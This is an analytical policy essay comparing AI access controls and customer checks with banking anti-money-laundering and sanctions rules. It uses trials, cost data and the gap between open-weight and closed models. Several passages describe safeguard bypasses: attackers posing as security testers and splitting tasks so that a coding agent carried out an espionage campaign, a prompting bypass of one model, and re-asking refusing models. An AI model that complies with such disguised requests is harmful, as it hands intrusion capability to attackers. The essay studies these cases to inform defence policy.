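Relying on identity checks to justify releasing a capability can increase risk. A company might hold back a model that is very good at biology, then decide that identity checks make it safe to sell to a few thousand verified customers. That is less risky than an open release but riskier than holding the model back, by an amount that depends on how many dangerous customers the checks miss. This choice rarely arises in finance, since no government is considering whether to abolish bank transfers. Anthropic's limit of 25 users on Specialized Access suggests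 keeping the group small enough for staff to examine each member individually, which is closer to a security clearance than to the way a bank treats its customers.

### Terrorist financing and proliferation financing

Laundering is in one respect a poor comparison. It follows a crime, and the bank's task is to spot money that came from one. When someone asks a model for help, there may not have been a crime yet. The password thief's three questions were harmless when the providers answered them, and became part of a crime only through what the thief did next.

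In terrorist financing, as in AI misuse, the harm comes after the transaction. The money may be a salary or a gift to a charity, and it is clean until someone uses it to pay for an attack. FATF therefore wants countries to make terrorist financing a crime even when the funds come from a lawful source and are never used in an attack. A bank looking for such payments can't rely on tracing the money to an earlier crime. It has to judge what the customer intends, as an AI provider does.

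Proliferation financing, the provision of money or financial services for weapons of mass destruction, is an even closer parallel because it often involves dual-use goods. A trading company might order high-precision machine tools from a respectable manufacturer and say that they are for making car parts. The bank sees a real payment for real goods at a normal price. It should process the payment if the tools are going to a car factory, but not if a front company is buying them for a missile programme. The same problem arises when the security engineer and the criminal send a model the same request. In both cases, the facts that matter, such as who the final user is and whether the work is authorised, lie outside the transaction.

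Sanctions lists are a strong tool for banks. FATF asks countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has named in connection with terrorism or proliferation, and software can check customers' names against the list in seconds. AI companies can and should screen against the same lists, but screening finds only people whom a government has already identified. Those people know they are listed and tend to use intermediaries, so banks also have to find out who owns a customer such as a trading company.

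Even with this tool, only 16% of the countries assessed by FATF and its regional partners were carrying out the UN's proliferation sanctions with high or substantial effectiveness, according to a June 2025 FATF report. The assessments rated whole national systems, including laws, supervision and results, so the figure doesn't mean that banks miss 84% of the payments. It also concerns sanctions on named parties, so it is little guide to how well countries find unnamed ones, which is harder. Still, the part of the financial system that most resembles the AI problem is one of the parts that countries have found most difficult to run.

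After a person sends money for an attack, someone else has to turn it into weapons, vehicles or travel, which gives the authorities time to freeze it. A person who gets a dangerous answer from a model has it immediately, though time may still pass before any harm occurs because they have to act on the answer.

### When knowledge is not enough

Experiments can help show how hard it is to put an answer to harmful use, and one large experiment has tested this in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless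 stand-in of a type used in gene therapy.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with language models. They then received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a long inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

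The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily produce. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed.

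The models helped with some things. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they got there about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a factor below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate.

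The participants' conversations help explain the gap between the predictions and the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

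On this evidence, written knowledge is a smaller part of making a biological weapon than the contrast with money suggests. A person with a correct answer would still need skill, equipment and materials, which gives other institutions a chance to intervene, for instance when a supplier asks why a private individual is ordering laboratory equipment. The harm can be contained after the AI has given the answer, much as the second premise requires, though not by the AI provider.

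This result supports limited conclusions. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models are well over a year old, and later or more specialised models could plausibly correct the weaknesses that held participants back, especially wrong DNA sequences. We can therefore infer little from a null result in the summer of 2025 about what a model released in late 2026 can do for a novice.

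The participants were also novices. A trained virologist already has the tacit knowledge and the laboratory, and may be missing only one piece of information. A single answer could then be enough, and the comparison with money would fail as described earlier. This complicates due diligence, because the virologist is also the customer with the best credentials. A check based on professional standing will mostly admit the people who could do the most with one answer.

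Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles. A person who receives working attack code can run it the same day, without a supplier, a laboratory or manual skill. The trial therefore supports the claim that knowledge alone may not be enough, but only for misuse that requires difficult physical work.

### One-time answers and continuing service

The other qualification is that much of what people now buy from AI companies is labour, rather than an answer they can keep. An agent might read thousands of files, try one approach, see it fail and try another. The customer gets no more of that work once the provider stops supplying it.

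Banks also provide both one-off and continuing services. A cash withdrawal is complete once the customer leaves the branch, but an account that receives weekly payments is useful to a criminal only while it stays open. Closing the account doesn't recover the money that has already passed through it, but it makes the next payment harder. Similarly, cutting off a criminal who needs an AI model every day doesn't take back what the model has already provided, but it makes further work harder.

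Even the novices in the laboratory used the models more as a service than as a reference book. They each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the 39 sessions, and many of these were probably about whatever had just gone wrong. If a provider had closed their accounts in the second week, they would have kept the instructions they already had but lost help with troubleshooting. That loss might not have changed the result, since the models improved completion so little, but it could matter a good deal with a model capable of guiding a novice to the finish.

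The clearest case of misuse as a service is the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each operation. The operators got the model to cooperate by posing as security testers and splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks.

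Here the attackers depended on the provider at almost every stage. A criminal who has obtained a piece of code never has to return, but these attackers needed the agent to keep examining systems, interpreting what it found and choosing what to try next. When Anthropic banned their accounts, that work stopped. Discovering the operation late was therefore still useful, as it is when a bank finds a laundering operation halfway through. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

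After the ban, the operators could still open new accounts under other names or move to another company's model, just as a launderer can try another bank. But while a bank can freeze stolen money, Anthropic could withdraw only its service, not the information the group had already copied from its victims' systems, and no court could usefully order that information's return.

The boundary between an answer and a service also moves as models improve. If a model can do only one step of an attack at a time, the attacker has to keep coming back, and the provider gets many chances to notice. A more capable agent may finish a complete tool in an hour, which the attacker can then use without the provider. But attackers may also delegate more of their daily work to agents and become more dependent on them. Both are plausible. Greater dependence would give the provider more time to act, but if a customer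 wants a finished tool, the provider has to act before the agent delivers it.

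## Misuse costs little, so spending thresholds fail

A provider that wants to stop an agent before it delivers a finished tool must decide early which customers to watch, and it can't study all of them closely. Banks have the same problem and partly solve it by looking at transaction amounts. The third premise is that AI providers can do the same, because customers who use or spend more are more dangerous.

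### Why banks can sort by amount

A threshold is useful when most innocent people stay below it and most criminals have to cross it. Money laundering meets both conditions fairly well. FATF's threshold for one-off transactions is 15,000 dollars or euros. Few people move more than that through a bank where they have no account, so nearly everyone is spared a check. A drug wholesaler with €2 million to launder would need 134 transactions to stay under the threshold. Each would take somebody's time, and the bank must count transactions together if they appear to be linked.

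Thresholds work less well against crimes that need little money. Some terrorist attacks have cost only a few thousand dollars, and a bank that looked only at amounts would let those payments through. FATF partly addresses this by requiring a check whenever there is suspicion, whatever the amount.

Amounts also matter because criminals often pay other people to launder their money, and launderers tend to charge a percentage. If the fee is 10%, the wholesaler pays €200,000 to launder €2 million, while a street dealer pays €2,000 to launder €20,000. If stricter checks make the work riskier and launderers raise the fee to 15%, the wholesaler loses another €100,000, even if the police arrest nobody and freeze nothing. Checks can therefore work like a tax on crime, with the biggest criminals paying the most. This may be the best defence of a system that recovers so little money, although it depends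 on how much the checks raise the fee.

### What $15,000 buys from a model

The price of using AI has fallen so quickly that most misuse requires little spending, and spending thresholds would usually miss it.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of ability) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics, at 50% to 52% a quarter, and more slowly in games, at 39% to 43%.

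Their clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model answered 75% of the questions correctly for an average of about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for 0.04 cents a question.

At $0.0004 per answer, $15,000 buys 37.5 million answers. Reading them all at one a minute, day and night, would take 71 years. In January 2025, the same money would have bought 50,000 answers.

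These figures are rough. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI, and real work also involves failed attempts and checking. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study which estimated that token prices for the same performance fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Another found that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Even at the slowest of these rates, the price drops by more than two thirds in a year.

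Misuse would cost little even if cheap models couldn't give dangerous help, because the best models are also cheap for one person's questions. The novices in Hong and colleagues' biology trial each sent roughly 900 prompts over eight weeks. At Claude Mythos 5.2's current price ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output), a prompt with 10,000 tokens of earlier conversation and a 2,000-token answer would have cost 16 cents, for a total of $144 per novice. The password thief's three requests, at 1,000 tokens an answer, would have cost about 12 cents.

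Many harmless customers spend far more. A chain of shops that uses a model to answer customer emails could pass $15,000 in a month. A threshold at that level would trigger a check on the chain but not on the thief. Lowering it to $100 would catch the biology novice, along with many programmers, but would still miss the thief.

Any such threshold would also go out of date quickly. Inflation lowers the real value of a bank's threshold, so it applies to slightly smaller transactions each year, but falling prices would make a spending threshold for AI looser. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a threshold of $15,000 would have to drop to about $1,150 after one year and $90 after two to cover the same amount of capability. Financial rules change much more slowly. FATF, for example, gave countries more than five years to apply its 2025 changes on payments.

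AI misuse also lacks the tax effect of money laundering. A launderer's fee is a percentage, so it grows with the crime, but the price of a model's help depends on the length of the text. A gang that extorts a million dollars from a hospital would barely be affected if its AI bill doubled from $144 to $288. Getting past an identity check adds a cost, but that cost is also about the same for a small fraud as for a large one.

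A provider could try to tax dangerous abilities by charging much more for them. At a hundred times the current price, the novice's eight weeks would cost $14,400. That would deter some people, but it would also deter volunteers who look for flaws in free software, and a successful gang could still pay. Anthropic doesn't charge extra for Mythos and relies on its application process instead.

### Tiers by ability

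The thief and the chain of shops differ in what they ask a model to do, so access tiers have to depend on the capability a customer wants. The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic already work this way. For example, a security firm applies for Daybreak Red because it needs to validate exploits, whether it expects to spend $50 or $500,000.

The drawback is that abilities are much harder to define than amounts. A bank clerk can easily see that a payment of €15,200 is above €15,000, but reviewers at an AI company may well disagree about whether a request is for "finding and confirming vulnerabilities", which Anthropic permits under Defense Access, or for "exploit development", which requires Red Team Access. The two overlap because people often confirm a vulnerability by writing a small program that exploits it.

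In OpenAI's example of the published flaw, only the highest level of access let the model attack a live system. That suggests one way to make the boundary clearer, because reviewers can observe an attack and agree fairly easily on whether the model carried it out. But a verified defender who has a working demonstration of the flaw can run it without the model's help, so the danger starts before the model reaches the boundary that is easiest to police.

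The same answer can also help a trained virologist far more than a novice, whereas €15,200 has the same value whoever holds it. A definition based only on the answer's text would have to treat the virologist and the novice alike.

Vague definitions make supervision harder too. An inspector can take a bank's one-off transactions above 15,000 dollars or euros and count how many lack a completed identity check. At an AI company, the inspector would have to judge what each request was for, and the company could dispute every case. A company that fears punishment might refuse anything close to the boundary. This would probably hurt the same kinds of users whose harmless requests Anthropic's older classifiers flagged by mistake.

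Banks have some experience with categories that aren't defined by a number, such as the "prominent public office" that led to extra checks on the deputy transport minister. Countries can publish lists of posts that count, and a bank can send doubtful cases to a senior manager. Similarly, AI companies can publish examples of permitted work for each tier and have staff decide unclear cases. The results will be less consistent than with a threshold in euros, but they should still sort customers better than a spending limit that most misuse never reaches.

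### Training a model takes a measurable amount of computing

The amount a customer buys is much more informative about people who build powerful models than about people who use them. Training a large model means running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and most developers rent the chips from a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme like the one banks use, with a threshold measured in computing operations.

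The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly what it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviewing the figure regularly.
2. The cloud company adds up each customer's operations from its billing records, which show the type of chip and the hours of use. It doesn't need to look at the customer's code or data.
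3. Warnings go off as a customer approaches the threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, so that the company can start its checks in time.
4. The company identifies the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, verifies the details against government registers and asks in general terms what the computing is for. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
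5. The company continues to watch overall usage for signs that it doesn't fit the stated purpose. It keeps records and reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, such as those on a sanctions list or with unexplained funding.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching the threshold takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months and, at $2 per chip-hour, about $139 million. Nobody reaches the threshold by accident, and a cloud company usually negotiates a contract before renting 10,000 chips to a customer.

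Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall either far below the threshold or far above it. Ordinary users would never face a check, and the few customers who did could afford one. Bank thresholds separate customers less cleanly, because many lawful payments are close to 15,000 dollars or euros. Egan and Heim contrasted their scheme with bank compliance, which by one estimate cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022.

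Egan and Heim also expected evasion. A developer might split a project among several accounts or cloud companies, as people split cash deposits. Splitting a large training run is harder than splitting deposits, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one closely connected cluster. Egan and Heim still wanted cloud companies to share information, possibly through private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

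A clear threshold still has to be enforced. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators largely failed to enforce the cash reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Egan and Heim therefore wanted a new unit in the Department of Commerce with the power to fine cloud companies and order them to cut customers off.

The proposal acknowledges two limits. Some dangerous models are small, including specialised ones for chemistry, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch far too many harmless projects. The scheme also covers only the computing used to develop models, not the computing used to run them. It can therefore identify a company that is building the next leading model, but it doesn't help against the password thief.

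### The US rule for cloud companies

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported that threshold because it excluded existing models but would capture the next generation. They also asked the department to collect data every six months on how much computing each region was renting below the threshold. A sudden rise from one country could mean that developers there were splitting their training runs.

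The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) followed on January 29. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, based the proposal partly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks in the SolarWinds breach. The order aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously.

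The proposal therefore had two levels of requirements. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, however little computing they used. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the companies would collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and would identify beneficial owners. If a foreign customer planned to train a large AI model, the company would also report the expected computing power, the start and end dates, details of the model and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The government could order a company to close a dangerous customer's account. Firms that resell cloud services would have the same duties.

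Only the reporting duty depended on the size of the model, and the proposal did not specify that size. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary of Commerce would publish the technical definition separately. The department could then have changed the threshold as training became more efficient, but companies had to comment on the rule without knowing whom it would cover.

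Allison and Triolo also noted that cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses, but would have to take the customer's word for things like safety testing and past security breaches. Foreign governments might also object to Washington's power to cut off their companies. Allison and Triolo still thought complaints were unlikely to stop the rule, which the department hoped to finish by the end of 2024.

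The Department of Commerce proposal appears never to have become final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal; its editors collected the text in March 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order that January.

A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

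Like KYC, the new rule requires a data centre to find out who ultimately owns its customer, and the amount of computing matters under both. But the rule is an export control that sorts customers mainly by nationality. It could cover both a Chinese university spin-off and a Chinese military supplier, but it would not cover a reckless developer in Texas. Heim and Egan had advised against such broad country restrictions in 2023. They preferred refusing only customers on the government's list of restricted entities, partly because broad limits would encourage customers to move to cloud companies outside US influence.

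### Cheaper training and longer-running agents

Training thresholds are also becoming less useful as methods improve, though more slowly than spending thresholds. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²⁴. A fixed threshold would still identify whoever was building the largest new models, but it would miss developers who were catching up with the old ones. The government could lower the threshold to find them, but it would then have to check more and more harmless customers.

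Long-running agents, however, make some kinds of misuse more expensive. One hacking group attacked about 30 organisations with Anthropic's coding agent. If a similar group used an agent that cost $100 a day and ran it for five days on each of 30 targets, it would spend $15,000, which would stand out among personal accounts. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running frontier models is becoming more expensive, even as any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so a group that always wants the newest model may have to spend more each year.

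But new abilities don't stay expensive for long. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by about 32% a quarter after two years. At the faster rate, the group's $15,000 operation would cost about $1,700 six months later. A spending threshold might catch the first groups to use a new ability on a large scale but miss those who copied them the following year.

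Businesses also run agents for days at a time, and many spend far more than this imaginary group. Cloud companies have a similar problem, since they can't always tell from outside whether a customer is training a model or running one. In 2023, Egan and Heim could assume that very heavy users of computing were few and mostly developers of leading models. As more companies run large numbers of agents, a scheme that counts all computing will put many more ordinary businesses above its threshold.

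Usage can still help a provider decide which accounts to examine, if the provider compares it with the work the customer described. If a small firm gets Red Team Access to test one client's network and then runs 50 agents for a month, the provider should ask why, just as the retired teacher's bank should ask about €40,000 from an unknown foreign company. Customers can easily evade even this check if they can split the work among accounts, as people do when they copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk.

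## A refused user can turn to another model

A customer who splits work among several accounts wants to stay with the same provider, but a user the provider refuses may do just as well by switching to another model. The fourth premise is that no other model will give that user nearly the same help without a check.

### Why one bank's refusal matters

If a bank closes a deputy minister's account over a contractor's payment, the deputy minister can apply to another bank, at home or abroad. But that bank should ask the same questions, because most countries have endorsed the FATF standard.

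Some countries apply the standard badly, and others pressure them to improve. FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses under its monitoring, and a "black list" of the countries it considers most dangerous, which has long included Iran and North Korea. Under Recommendation 19, banks must apply enhanced due diligence to customers from a country when FATF calls for it. A government that lets its banks accept anyone therefore makes foreign business slower and more expensive for its honest companies, which gives it a reason to tighten its rules.

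AI companies have no comparable international standard, and they differ widely in what they check. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the two-week delay to evaluate the model with vetted security partners, then released the weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

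A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer log how people use it. The developer also permanently gives up classifiers and bans, because they too depend on controlling access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

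The refusals are weak even before anyone removes them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When that model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

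GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people would have to use it through a company that runs it. Such a company could check its customers as OpenAI does, but people refused elsewhere will always be attracted to one that doesn't. People can run smaller models themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

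### What a refusal can prevent

When a provider refuses a dangerous customer, it prevents only the harm that the customer could not do with a substitute. For a particular person and a particular kind of harm, the risk added by access is

added risk = P(harm with the gated model) − P(harm with the best ungated substitute)

A gated model is one that the provider offers only to customers who pass a check. The best ungated substitute is the model that would help the person most without requiring a check. If no ungated model would help, the second term is the person's chance of success with search engines and textbooks.

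Suppose a gated model would give each attacker a 5% chance of success. The table shows what happens if the substitute is already as good, catches up within six months, or never catches up. The percentages are invented.

| Case | Substitute now | Added risk now | Substitute in six months | Added risk in six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gap | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| A gap of some months | 2% | 3 points | 5% | 0 |
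| A lasting gap | 2% | 3 points | 2% | 3 points |

Suppose 100 attackers apply every six months and the provider refuses them all. The refusals prevent no attacks in the first case. In the second, they prevent three attacks in the first six months and none afterwards. In the third, they prevent three every six months for as long as the gap lasts. The check burdens honest customers in all three cases.

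### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on December 3, 2026. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, which puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier.

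The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Earlier open-weight leaders were between 71 and 130 days behind when they were released. The 93-day gap doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with a score of 368. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

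The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) measured it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's general capability index. The best open-weight model on October 16 was GLM-5.3. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting back from October gives a gap of six to seven months. The gap would be nearly two months shorter if counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

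Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November, so the gap could have widened or narrowed since then.

AISI's July estimate uses tests that are closer to real attacks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. But if the difference is real, a refused user would lose more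 when they need an agent to carry out a whole attack than when they need help with one step.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are roughly four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in its training data, so public benchmarks may understate the gap.

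There is much less evidence about biology. The SaferAI evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cybersecurity tasks, but AISI warns against applying its own cybersecurity results to other abilities.

These estimates all suggest that the second row of the table is the usual case. Even if the average gap is some months, there may be no gap for many requests.

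### One exploit, reproduced by every model

One such request caused alarm in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

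Anthropic then gave the same work to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

For that request, the added risk was close to zero, because a criminal whom Fable 5 refused could have got the same code from Kimi K2.7, with no account and no log. Kimi matters most on the list because the other seven models are closed, so their providers can refuse a request, watch for repeated attempts and ban an account. If only the closed models had produced the code, several companies would just have needed to block the same request.

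The tests covered only the output of one bypass, so they don't show that everything Fable 5 could do had a substitute. The most dangerous request a model can fulfil may be very different from the one that got through. Anthropic claimed only that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It also said that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. For a request that needed that ability, Kimi K2.7 would have been a poor substitute, and the added risk could have been large.

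Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift controls on two of its products. Anthropic chose the comparison models and judged whether their code was equivalent, and the announcement omits success rates and how much guidance each model received. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts after detailed hints is a much worse substitute than one that succeeds immediately. However, Amazon and the government took part in the review, and anyone with the prompts could repeat the test on Kimi. The government lifted the controls on June 30, but the comparison may not have been the reason, since Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

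That classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the substitutes, this inconvenienced its customers for very little safety benefit. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that a small bypass won't reach the dangerous ones. This is reasonable for a model with abilities that others lack, but it means Anthropic was also refusing requests when refusal had no effect.

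Anthropic has proposed that the industry consider substitutes when judging a bypass. Under its draft framework, companies would score each bypass on four criteria. The first, "capability gain", is how far the bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Capability gain is close to the added risk defined above. The same bypass would score lower each time a better open-weight model came out.

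This way of scoring has a weakness if companies count each other's closed models as existing tools. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that checking its own customers would achieve nothing, because a refused customer could go to the other two. If all three checked their customers, the refused customer could not get an equally capable model from any of them. Banks are in the same position, which is why FATF wants all of them to follow the rules. A fair comparison would therefore count only the models that providers can no longer withhold.

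### Why substitutes for a bank cost more

Criminals who can't use a bank can carry cash, buy cryptocurrency, or use hawala, an informal system in which a broker in one city takes the customer's money and a partner in another city pays the recipient. Few people think banks should therefore stop checking customers, so defenders of AI due diligence can fairly ask why AI companies should stop checking theirs just because open-weight models are available.

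Pushing criminals out of banks makes their work slower and riskier, because the substitutes have serious drawbacks. A million euros in 50-euro notes weighs about 18 kilograms, and a courier can be robbed or caught. Hawala brokers charge fees and may cheat a customer who can't go to court. Cryptocurrency is easier to move, but its value can fall overnight, and FATF wants the exchanges that turn it into ordinary money to check their customers too.

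An open-weight model can be cheaper than the model it replaces. At advertised prices, one run against AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with the closed models that performed similarly to the open-weight ones, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A refused user who switches also avoids the provider's monitoring. They get a less capable model and lose some convenience if they have to set up the software themselves. The inconvenience of substitutes is therefore a weaker defence of due diligence in AI than in finance. The defence still applies to some extent to careless or unskilled people, who may give up when the first service refuses them.

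### What a delay is worth

A temporary gap can have lasting value if defenders use it. In the second row of the table, the attackers' chance of success rises from 2% to 5% when the substitute catches up. If defenders have repaired nothing by then, the refusals have mostly postponed the harm. But if they have spent the six months using the gated model to find and repair weaknesses, the improved substitute may still give attackers only a 2% chance.

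Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after the announcement, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. The head start was short, and finding a vulnerability protects users only once they have installed the repair.

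Repairs can even help attackers for a while, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments.

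Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so a substitute model that works against one target may fail against another. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed on October 27. Both browsers now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. Six months is plenty of time to fix a browser but may be too short for a power station whose owner updates its control software every few years.

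Some commentators doubt that the delay achieved much. The newsletter writer Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert expected more incidents, but as a faster version of an existing trend rather than a sudden change, and pointed out that little seemed to have happened in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

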